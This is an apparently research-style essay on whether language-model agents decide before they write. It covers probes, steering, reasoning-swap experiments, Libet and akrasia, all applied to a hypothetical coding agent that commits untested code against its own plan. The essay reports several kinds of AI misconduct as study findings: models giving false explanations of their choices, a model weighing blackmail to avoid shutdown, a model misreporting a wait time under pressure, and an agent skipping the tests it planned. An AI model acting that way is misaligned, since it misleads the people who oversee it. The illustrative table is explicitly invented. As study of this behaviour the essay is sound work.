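If you know a friend's tastes, you can often predict what they will order before they have opened the menu, even though they haven't decided yet. Similarly, a probe that scores 0.95 could be detecting a tendency that makes one action likely but doesn't determine it.

The probe could also be detecting a fact about the request. Whether a model should call a tool depends mostly on whether a suitable one is available, which the prompt shows. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows how easily this could happen. Its probes, trained to identify locked files from an agent's internal activity, did hardly better than a classifier that used only the words in the prompt (0.79 against 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5). Steering doesn't rule this out for tool calls, because making a model more likely to classify a tool as suitable would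 also make it call the tool. The "baby Shark" case fits this explanation quite well, since the steered model's output included an argument that the request needed the volume tool.

The signal also changes as the model writes. Probes for tool calls became noticeably less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered. Mirtaheri and Belkin found a similar dip in one set of tests on Qwen3-8B. A probe identified the hinted answer with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. In the middle, its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and near the end it was 95%. The dip suggests that the question was open again, since a settled decision might be expected to last. However, a language model can look back at its activity from earlier in the prompt, so the information may have remained available even when the probe couldn't find it in the current activity.

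The early and late readings for tool calls disagreed in up to a fifth of cases, and more often in GPT-OSS-20B. If the early reading reflected a decision, the model must have changed its decision in these cases, but if it reflected only a leaning, the model may have decided just once.

The steering results also suggest that written reasoning contributes to the choice. The strongest steering flipped 26–62% of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning turned on and 18–29% with it turned off, and the model was easier to steer with reasoning on in all four comparisons. If the reasoning only came after the model had already made its choice, turning it off should have made little difference. The steering probably affected the reasoning, which then affected the action.

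Both Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues also kept steering the model while it wrote. Their results show that sustained steering along an early direction can change the outcome, but not that the model's state before the first word had fixed it. Stopping the steering when the reasoning began would be a better test. Cox and colleagues repeated their steering on a model built for reasoning, and it flipped few answers.

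These models are all small compared with those behind current coding agents, and most of the choices had only two possible outcomes. A plan covers choices that come later, after the agent has learned more. The parser agent wrote its plan before it had seen the bug, so its internal activity could not have reflected how short the fix would be. At most, the agent could have been disposed to skip the tests if the fix looked easy.

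### Where the written reasoning does the work

Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with agents that had to archive log files without touching any that were locked. Background events kept locking and unlocking files. Each announcement named the file but not its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

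The researchers then changed the text before the action at a set of saved decision points. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts with no reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Filling the space with dots made almost no difference. A correct table of every file's lock lowered the rate only to 32%, so the reasoning must have done more than supply the facts, and it seems to have connected them to an action.

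In the most direct test, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, but never when given the reasoning written for the locked version. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the agent changed whether it moved the file in at most two pairs. In this experiment, the written reasoning almost determined the action by itself. Qwen3-8B also followed the swapped reasoning when the file's lock status had changed partway through the history, but Qwen3.5-9B mostly did not.

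Older text can also have this effect, which matters for plans that stay in the prompt. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it moved the file in 31 of these cases if its old notes were still in the prompt, and in 10 if they were not. When it reasoned again with the notes still there, it moved the file in 21. So an agent may follow something it wrote earlier even after the facts have changed.

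Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied maths problems that models got wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning. They removed reasoning steps one by one and kept each removal only if the model could still reliably reach the right answer. On average, models needed only 18–31% of the steps, depending on the model and the problems. Probes of the model's activations could identify the important steps with at least 80% accuracy before the model had written the steps that depended on them.

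*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on a "maximally serial" task, roughly one whose steps have to happen in sequence, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of what it writes. Training cannot produce a model of this type that keeps its accuracy without the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut the reasoning of eight models on seven benchmarks at points where the model already seemed sure of its answer. The steps after the cut tended to add nothing on tasks with simple answers, but this pattern disappeared or reversed on tasks that needed a lot of computation.

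Cutting and editing reasoning have weaknesses as tests. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting reasoning also removes information, so a changed answer may only reflect missing facts. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) notes that if researchers edit one step but keep the text after it, the model has to continue from text it wouldn't have written. The swaps in the file experiment avoid much of this problem because the model wrote each piece of reasoning in full for a nearly identical history.

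Written reasoning can determine an answer even when the model later gives a different explanation. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into the reasoning of three models, including the much larger DeepSeek-R1. For example, if the request was for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the inserted sentence might give a reason to leave out Einstein. The targeted items normally appeared in over 99% of answers, but in only 7–44% after the insertion, depending on the model and the reason.

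The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models mentioned the inserted reason 1–18% of the time when it was hatred of humans, and 14–71% of the time when it was more respectable, such as pseudoscientists having misused Einstein's name. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The inserted sentence was close to an instruction because it told the model what to leave out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that text in that position can control an answer than that a model's own reasoning usually does.

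### What a model can put into words

A probe looks for one fact that researchers have picked in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic instead looked for anything a model was ready to output in words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human mind in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan about where to shop with the unnoticed adjustments that keep a reader upright.

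For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction of internal activity that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and together they explained at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

This small part had a large effect on tasks that required reasoning. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time.

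The researchers also changed Claude's choice in a task where it saw a history of choices between A and B and learned that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then reply with only one letter. Before it replied, words like "repeat" or "switch" were active internally, depending on which suited the outcome. Swapping them made Claude choose the other letter. This is better evidence of an internal choice than a probe score, because the researchers changed the model's own assessment of what to do. But Claude couldn't reason in text, so it had to settle the question internally.

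Other abilities did not depend on this part of the activity. After Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in that activity. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In a similar test, changing the number that represented a line's length changed the length Claude reported but not where it broke its lines, an automatic habit that the information guided by another route.

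If committing straight after a small edit is a habit like this, it could influence the parser agent without the agent being able to report it, so the agent's plan might leave it out. Nobody has tested this for commits, and the researchers say they can't predict in advance which tasks will depend on the workspace. Their method also detects only ideas that a single word can express, and it doesn't show how those ideas fit together.

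Even a clear reading of the workspace can be a poor guide to what the model will do. In one test, Claude learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Before Claude had written anything, "leverage" and "threatening" were among the words active in its workspace. It may have considered blackmail, but it didn't attempt it in any of 180 runs.

### The readiness potential

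Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about a similar early signal in people since 1983. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot moving round a clock face when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of activity, called the *readiness potential*, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The volunteers reported becoming aware of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins such movements before the person is aware of wanting to make them, although he thought people could still stop themselves.

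Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed another explanation in 2012. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down partly at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. This includes only drifts that ended in a crossing, so the average rises smoothly even if nothing determined the movement until just before it happened.

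Mele objects that wanting to flex is different from deciding to flex. People have many urges they don't act on, and a decision settles which urges, if any, they will follow. The early brain activity could be an urge or one of its causes, and the decision could come later, around the time the volunteers reported.

Mele's distinction applies well to language models, provided that "urge" means only a leaning and not a feeling. An early signal for a tool call may be a leaning that the model will act on unless it finds a reason against it. That would explain why tool choices almost never change while answers to maths problems usually do. The tool tasks may have included almost no reasons to change the first leaning, so the stability of those choices doesn't show that the model had already decided.

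Schurger's criticism of Libet applies less well to this experiment. Libet's method left out build-ups of brain activity that didn't lead to movement, but Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested their probes on requests that ended without a tool call, so the early signal does predict the outcome. They could also alter the signal and see the choice change, which Libet could not do.

Libet's volunteers had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas a request to a model normally contains reasons for or against using a tool. A model that responds to those reasons before it writes anything may have made a quick judgment, which can still be a good one. The volunteers also reported the spot's position after they had moved, so the report couldn't affect the movement. A model writes its reasoning before it acts and then reads it back, and in the file experiment, changing that text was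 enough to change what the agent did.

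## How can one tell a slip from a change of mind or an empty plan?

Mouseli and Moayedi swapped an agent's written reasoning for text from a nearly identical history and checked whether its next action changed. Developers can run the same kind of experiment on a plan. The parser agent's log fits four diagnoses: the agent slipped, it changed its mind, its plan was empty, or something outside the planner and the executor determined what it did. All four are consistent with what happened in that session, but each implies different behavior in slightly different circumstances. With software agents, developers can often find out what would have happened by copying the project and the prompt as they stood just before the commit, changing one thing, and running the agent from there a hundred times.

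One can check the harness's log and the saved prompt without running an experiment. If a filter blocked the test command, the log should contain a request for the tests followed by a refusal. If the harness dropped the plan from the prompt, the saved prompt won't contain it.

### Replacing the plan

If a plan guides the executor, a different plan should lead to different actions. The developer can replace "run the tests" with another line and count how often the agent tests before committing. If the agent slipped or changed its mind, the plan normally governs whether it tests, so the count should change a lot. The count should hardly change if the plan was empty, or if the model's internal activity had settled what the agent would do before the model wrote the plan, so this test can't separate those two diagnoses.

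Simply deleting the plan makes a poor comparison. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replayed the same series of actions with and without the exchange in which an agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal activity. The activity matched almost exactly up to the plan. After that, the two versions differed in content, length, the position of every later word and the structure of the conversation. To isolate the effect of the content, researchers need to compare the plan with filler of the same length, a shuffled version and a paraphrase.

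*Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) used controls like these on maths problems. Before planning how to solve a problem, its models wrote a "preplan" about what they had to solve, which the researchers then replaced. Scored on its most common answer from 16 attempts, the model Qwen3-4B got 97.2% of problems right with its own preplan, 96.4% with the preplan's sentences shuffled, 94.2% with a placeholder that had no content, and 46.8% with a preplan from a different problem. Since the placeholder did little harm, the collapse must have come from the content of the wrong preplan. But the model also barely needed a preplan, because it did almost as well with the placeholder. So an agent that follows a bad replacement plan may still have got little guidance from its own.

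An action that matches a plan is much weaker evidence that the plan guided it than an action that changes when the plan is edited. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by having them fill in a structured form, such as a marking scheme for a chemistry answer, and then give a result that followed from the form by a fixed rule. The researchers then edited the form and asked for the result again. On three of four benchmarks, the models' consistency fell by about 18–23 percentage points on average when their results had to match the edited form as well as the original. In one task, models traced a short program step by step and predicted its output. The largest model's prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time but an edited trace only 17% of the time, probably because it could work out the output from the program itself. Most of the inconsistency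 disappeared when the models could pass the form to a tool that applied the rule, much as a program can make an agent follow its plan by enforcing it.

Some of those edits put an error into a correct trace, so a model that ignored them gave the right answer. An agent that ignores a bad plan may also be showing good judgment. The developer should therefore replace "run the tests" with a step that is just as sensible, such as asking a colleague to review the change.

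A line in a plan can also affect more than the step it names. Liu and colleagues found that removing a phase from SWE-agent's plan lowered its success rate even when the agent usually skipped that phase. If the parser agent edits more carefully when its plan mentions tests, that line is not empty, even if the agent never runs the tests.

### Pointing out the mismatch

The developer can also stop the agent before it commits, show it that the plan lists a test run but the log contains none, and ask it to correct whatever is wrong. Whether the agent corrects its actions or the plan is evidence of what the plan was, as with Anscombe's shopping list. An agent that slipped should run the tests. An agent that changed its mind should go ahead with the commit and revise the plan, citing a reason that was available before the developer stepped in. If the plan was empty, the agent had not settled on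 either course, so its response will probably depend on how the developer words the message.

The message is new input to any agent, and its wording may sound like a complaint, so a model may run the tests only because somebody seems to want them. The developer can check for this by sending the same message about a step where the plan is at fault, such as updating a changelog that the project doesn't keep. An agent that merely complies will create a changelog instead of responding to the facts and deleting the step. The agent's explanation is also unreliable evidence, because models can invent reasons for choices that researchers imposed on them by steering.

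Even a clear mismatch doesn't settle which side should change. Agolli (2026) argues this in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* for agents that keep a conclusion they judge unjustified. One agent soundly infers that a piece of software has a security flaw, then accepts a mistaken warning that its reasoning was probably defective. Another sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, and the agent correctly judges its conclusion unsupported. Both agents keep their conclusions, and the conflict looks the same in each, but only the first should keep its conclusion.

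Agolli also gives a numerical version. Two agents each reach 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning. Each agent judges all 1,000 unjustified but keeps 140. The first agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, while the second keeps 45 sound and 95 unsound. If each sound conclusion kept earns a point and each unsound one loses a point, the first agent scores 50 and the second −50. A rule that makes them drop whatever they judge unjustified brings both scores to 0, which harms the first agent and helps the second. Both agents go against their own judgment 140 times, so the frequency of the conflict doesn't distinguish them.

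A self-assessment that is usually right can still be wrong in most of the cases where the agent goes against it. In another of Agolli's examples, an agent's self-assessment is right about 920 of 1,000 conclusions, but wrong about 57 of the 101 that it rejects and the agent keeps. The agent has an internal signal that its reasoning was sound, which its self-assessment can't use, and the agent keeps rejected conclusions mainly when that signal is present.

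Agolli's paper is about beliefs and an agent's assessment of them, but its reasoning can be adapted to plans and actions. A planner's rule that tests must be run before commits could be right for most commits and still be wrong in most of the cases where the executor skips the tests, if the executor skips them only after seeing that a fix is trivial. To decide whether the plan or the executor's choice should prevail, a developer needs evidence from outside the conflict, such as how often the untested commits break something.

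### Looking for a reason before the departure

A change of mind should have a cause that comes before the action. The clearest case would be an agent that deletes "run the tests" from its plan, notes that the project's test database is down, and then commits. If the agent deletes the line only after committing, it may just be making the plan match what it did.

Many agents don't record when they revise a plan, so the developer has to search the log for new information that could have prompted a revision. The log nearly always contains some, but it may not have been a reason to revise the plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that was useless because there was no door. The model still picked it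 up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when one route contained a useless key and in 75.5% when neither did. If the model strayed towards a useless key, the log would show a new object followed by a departure from the best route. Calling that departure a change of mind would make it sound more reasonable than it was.

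To test whether a fact affected the agent's choice, the developer can change it and rerun the agent. If the parser agent skipped the tests because the fix was one character long, it should run them when the fix is forty lines long. But that result would also fit a habit of treating short edits casually, without weighing the risk. A one-character edit to code that the whole project depends on would help to distinguish these explanations, because the agent should test it if it weighs the risk but not if it reacts only to length.

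The agent may also have acted sensibly on a false belief. Arghal and colleagues used probes to read the model's internal map of the grid and its planned moves, and found that its actions broadly fitted this rather coarse map. Similarly, the parser agent may have mistakenly believed that the tests had already run. The developer can ask about this in a copy of the session, so the question can't affect the original run.

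Finally, an agent that always skips the tests may be unable to run them. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure can reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. A simple way to check is to order the agent to run the tests.

### Changing the consequences

The remaining test changes the effects the plan or the action would have, to see which process adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides the formal basis for this test. It defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

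Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changed the 0.9 to 0.1, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change would go left.

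Kenton and colleagues call the rule that sets a variable's value its *mechanism*. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its way of choosing, and the mechanism of the outcome includes the odds on where the cheese is. A variable $D$ is a decision if there is some outcome $U$ for which both of these conditions hold:

- The mechanism of $D$ responds to changes in the mechanism of $U$, even if $U$ has no further effects.
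- This response disappears if $D$ no longer affects anything.

The mouse's choice meets both. If the ice made its position completely random, the mouse would have no reason to choose differently when the cheese moved.

We can draw the parser agent as two nodes, a plan $P$ and an action $A$, followed by an outcome $U$:

$$P \rightarrow A \rightarrow U$$

Suppose a server starts testing every commit and rejecting any that fail, so running the tests beforehand only costs time. The developer has to control which stage learns this, since planner and executor often share a prompt. The possible results are:

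- The planner drops the test step when it learns of the server, and the executor changes what it does only when the plan changes. The plan is then the decision about testing.
- The executor stops testing when it learns of the server, while the planner goes on listing the tests. The action is then the decision.
- Each adapts while the developer holds the other fixed. The agent then makes two decisions.
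- Neither adapts. By this criterion neither is a decision, although the agent may simply have failed to take in the news.

The second condition in the definition separates decisions from predictions. A planner that only forecast the executor's behaviour would also drop the test step if it predicted that the executor would stop testing. To distinguish the two, the developer can tell the planner that the executor won't see the plan. A forecast should still change with the news about the server, because its accuracy never depended on influencing the executor, whereas a plan written to control the executor should no longer change. This check can fail because a model trained to write sensible plans may keep adjusting them even when told that nothing will read them.

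Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables a diagram includes. If it leaves out a decision but includes something the decision affects, the method labels the affected variable as the decision. A diagram without the plan could therefore make the action look like the decision even if the executor only carries out the plan. The result also depends on how detailed the diagram is. In one type of learning system, a critic estimates the value of each possible action and an actor uses those estimates to choose. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different aims, a coarser one contains a single agent that chooses actions, and both are accurate. The method treats two decision-makers with exactly the same aim as one agent, but whether a planner and an executor in conflict are one agent is a further question.

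Kenton and colleagues also count an agent's choice as a decision when a human may override it before it takes effect, because the agent would adapt to how the overrides work. By the same reasoning, an executor that issues a test command has decided to test, even if a filter blocks the command.

Their definition of an agent excludes many finished systems. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by itself, although the thermostat and its designers together are. The same is true of most policies learned by reinforcement learning once training ends. A language agent can adapt to new information in its prompt, so it more plausibly makes decisions while it runs.

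*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the method as arbitrary because, in an example like the mouse, the method finds an agent if the diagram includes nodes for the mechanisms but not if it omits them. The paper instead proposes a measure of degree, based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. This suits language agents better than a yes-or-no verdict, since an executor may adapt to the server in only six runs out of ten.

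### What was the agent trying to achieve?

Even if the executor decided to commit, we may not know what it was trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intending an outcome in a way that developers can test. An agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the outcome too. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still burn down the garage if her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

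The behavioural version of the test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the agent always acts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, a condition that language models meet only roughly.

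The parser agent's developer could guarantee that the user will approve any plan. If the agent then leaves out "run the tests", it had probably included the line to win approval. If it still includes the line, but drops it when told the tests have already passed, it was probably trying to make sure the parser works.

Telling an agent that an outcome is already guaranteed can change its behavior even if it never intended that outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made it clear what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm, though a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Telling the parser agent that the tests have passed could similarly remind it that tests exist.

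Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. Their test could therefore show why the parser agent wrote the line about tests, but not that the line settled what the agent would do later.

### Moving the plan and the action separately

To find out whether an agent really has two conflicting attitudes, Agolli proposes a *double dissociation*, a pattern that neuropsychologists use as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. In Agolli's case, the experiment has two halves:

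1. Keep the warning about the agent's reasoning fixed and change its internal signal that the reasoning was sound. The agent should change whether it keeps its conclusion, but not its assessment of whether the conclusion is justified.
2. Keep the signal fixed and change the track record of whoever gave the warning. The assessment should change, but the agent should still keep its conclusions when the signal is strong.

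Agolli describes this experiment but did not run it. To adapt it to the parser agent, the developer could vary the size of the edit while keeping the project's written rules the same, and ask a copy of the agent for a fresh plan each time. The developer could then keep the edit the same and change the rules from requiring tests to making them optional. If the edit's size changes only the action and the rules change only the plan, the plan and the action have separate sources, and the plan is not guiding the action.

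If the action was a slip, by contrast, changing the rules should alter the plan and, in most runs, the action too. If the agent changed its mind, its fresh plan should match the new action. Both halves of the experiment are necessary because, if only the action changes, the reason might just be that the plan is harder to change.

### How much mismatch would there be anyway?

An agent's actions will sometimes differ from its plan even when it has no pressure to depart from it, so a raw mismatch rate is hard to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured how often small open models act against their own moral judgment. In one scenario, the model plays Dana, a hospital administrator who must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A wait below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. In separate calls, the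 model chooses an action as Dana and judges which option would be right for her. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

In 19% of the scenarios that passed a screening, OLMo-3 usually took an action it had judged wrong. Yielding to pressure doesn't explain all of these cases, because each scenario had a twin with the same options and no pressure, and the figure for the twins was still 10%. The mismatch is partly noise, since paraphrasing the question changed which option the model judged right in 30% of the scenarios. The two questions also differed in form, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter.

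Pressure therefore explains only the excess over the twins. In the scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, this excess was 0.10 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.19). A more precise measure, which used the model's probabilities for each option instead of sampled answers, gave 0.054 (interval 0.021 to 0.086). So the effect is probably real but much smaller than the 0.19 rate suggests. That rate also isn't the model's overall rate of wrong actions, because the screening kept only scenarios where the model chose the wrong action fairly often.

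The study also checked that it could detect a large gap. When OLMo-3 was instructed to take the wrong action, the proportion rose to 0.58. This check makes a finding of no gap more informative. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap, but the study detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same Llama base model. Results for one agent may therefore not apply to another, even when they share a base model.

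A study of plans needs similar comparisons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's figure for the steps that coding agents abandon has no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of it came from reasons to depart from the plan and how much from noise. To measure the noise, a developer could ask the parser agent for its plan several times in different words. If "run the tests" appears in only 80% of the plans, there would be some mismatches even if the agent's plans and actions agreed on average.

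### The parser agent on trial

The table applies the tests to the parser agent, using invented results. Each number is out of 100 runs. The agent's original plan includes the test step.

| What the developer does | Invented result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the agent from just after the edit, with no changes | 30 untested commits | This is the baseline |
| Orders it to run the tests | 1 untested commit | It is able to test |
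| Replaces the test step with an equally sensible one | 68 untested commits | The plan is not empty |
| Stops it before an untested commit and points out the mismatch | Runs the tests in 91 | It slipped |
| Points out that it hasn't updated a changelog that doesn't exist | Deletes the step in 88 | It doesn't just comply with messages |
| Makes the fix forty lines long | 28 untested commits | The short fix did not change its mind |
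| Tells only the planner that a server tests every commit | Drops the test step in 84 | The planner adapts |
| Does the same, but says that the executor won't see the plan | Drops the test step in 12 | The plan is not just a forecast |
| Tells only the executor about the server, with the old plan in place | 33 untested commits | The executor hardly adapts |
| Makes tests optional in the project's rules, then asks for a new plan and runs it | Drops the test step in 75, with 61 untested commits | Plan and action move together |

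These results favour a slip, because the plan normally governs whether the agent tests, and the agent corrects its action when it departs from the plan. The plan would have looked empty if replacing the test step had left about 30 untested commits. A change of mind would have been more likely if lengthening the fix had cut the number of untested commits to three.

But the results describe the agent's tendencies, so they may not show what happened in the original session, which was a single run. If an agent slips in 25 runs out of 100 and changes its mind in five, it commits untested code in both cases, and the logs may look identical. The agent tested in 70 runs with the original plan and in 32 with the replacement, so it would probably have tested in nearly half of the 70 without the line, but nobody can tell in which ones.

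An agent can also have two sufficient causes for the same action. If its plan and a trained habit would each make it run the tests, replacing the plan changes nothing, so the plan looks empty even if it was guiding the agent. To find out, the developer would have to weaken the habit, perhaps by steering the model's internal activity. Steering might also help distinguish an empty plan from a course the model had fixed in advance, but it requires access to that activity, which users of commercial models don't usually have.

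The hardest case is an agent that sometimes departs from its plan for no reason anyone can find. Since the model picks its next command partly at random, a few untested commits may be due to chance. We could say that the agent reconsidered its plan and chose badly, or that it slipped without reconsidering. If it records nothing, no fact in its prompt changes how often it commits untested code, and it gives both kinds of answer when asked, these descriptions predict the same behaviour in every test in the table.

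## What does a lasting gap between plan and action show about the agent?

A single untested commit may be due to chance. But suppose the parser agent fixes a hundred small bugs over several months, listing a test run in every plan and skipping the tests 90 times. It nearly always tests after large edits, and it will run the tests whenever someone orders it to. Calling the skipped tests slips doesn't explain much, because the agent skips them after nearly every small fix.

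People can have this gap between plan and action too. Some plan every Sunday to exercise that week and hardly ever do, and philosophers disagree about what this shows. The agent may be acting against its own judgment, or its actions may reflect what it values better than its plans do. There may be two agents, or less of an agent than the plans suggest. The correct description may also just be whichever one best predicts what the agent does.

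### Knowing better and committing anyway

*Akrasia* is acting against one's own judgment about what is best to do. Donald Davidson gave the standard modern account in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains it in detail. On Davidson's definition, a person acts akratically if they intentionally do one thing while believing they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered.

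Davidson was certain that people sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse, but two plausible principles together seem to rule this out. The first is that people who judge one action better than another want to do it more. The second is that people who want to do one action more, and believe they are free to do either, will do that one if they intentionally do either.

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". A detective may find that all the evidence he has seen points to one suspect, but not yet conclude that the suspect did it. Similarly, someone may judge that one action is better *in light of all the reasons they have considered* without concluding outright that it is better. The two principles apply only to the outright conclusion, which the akratic person never reaches. They therefore don't contradict themselves, but they are irrational, because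 they violate what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do what you judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

A layered agent fits this account quite well. The planner could weigh the reasons and favour testing, but nothing may turn that result into a conclusion that controls the next command. A program that forced the executor to follow the plan would supply the missing step.

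Bratman's example of Sam suggests that Davidson's account is too narrow. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. He tells a friend that it would be best to stop, but keeps drinking. Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't really concluded that stopping would be better, but nothing in the story suggests he is still making up his mind.

Departing from a plan is weak evidence of akrasia, because the plan "run the tests" doesn't include a judgment that testing is better than committing. The agent must also still hold that judgment when it acts. If it has dropped the judgment, it has only changed its mind. A developer could check this by copying the session just before the commit and asking the copies what it would be best to do. If they consistently answer that the tests should run first, and the agent commits anyway, akrasia is a reasonable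 description. The case is stronger if the agent usually acts on its judgments elsewhere.

Richard Holton distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to, and cheerfully admits the inconsistency. This man is akratic, but most people wouldn't call him weak-willed. They would if he had repeatedly vowed to give up meat and then given in to a steak. For Holton, weakness of will is an unreasonable failure to keep a *resolution*, an intention formed partly to defeat temptations the person expects to feel. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like isn't weak-willed if they drink when the thirst becomes terrible.

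On this view, the wording of the plan matters. "Run the tests, even if the fix looks trivial" is much closer to a resolution than "run the tests". If the agent writes the longer version and then skips the tests because the fix looks trivial, it has failed in Holton's sense, even if it no longer judges that testing would be better.

Alison McIntyre, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people who break a resolution usually do better to admit they should have kept it than to rationalize breaking it. Developers have a practical reason to agree, because an agent that commits untested code and records that it should have tested it leaves them a useful warning. They lose that warning if the agent persuades itself that the tests were unnecessary.

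### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher R. M. Hare denied that akrasia is possible because he thought that what people freely do reveals what they really judge they ought to do. Someone who says "I ought to test this" while freely doing something else may be using "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what most people would say. It is natural to suspect the same of a language model, whose plan may only repeat what such plans usually contain. But Hare's view seems too strong as a claim about people. J. L. Austin described a dinner guest who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each person. The guest may be going against his principles, but he stays calm and in control of himself.

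Nomy Arpaly offers a better argument for identifying an agent with its actions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't, and he despises himself for his weakness. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that whether Huck deserves praise depends on why he couldn't do it. If he was merely squeamish, he did the right thing by accident. But his time with Jim may have led him to perceive Jim as a person like himself, although he has never drawn that conclusion. In that case he was responding to the fact that made his action right, and Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge".

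Arpaly gives a less dramatic example, Emily, who has always thought she should finish her PhD in chemistry. She is restless and unhappy, and her talents lie elsewhere. If she quits on impulse, she goes against her best judgment, but quitting fits most of her other beliefs and desires. Arpaly thinks this fit can make quitting rational.

The same could be true of the parser agent. Suppose it skips tests almost only for changes to comments and error messages, but tests even one-character edits to code that the whole project uses. Its actions then respond to risk, while its plans include the same line every time, so its actions are better evidence of what it is trying to achieve. If it responds only to the length of the edit, its good record is accidental, like the squeamish Huck's good deed.

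An agent's actions can also reflect worse on it than its plans do. Arpaly points out that people with wonderful convictions who behave badly are just as common as people like Huck. An agent that plans thorough tests but skips them on risky changes may give little weight to whether the code works.

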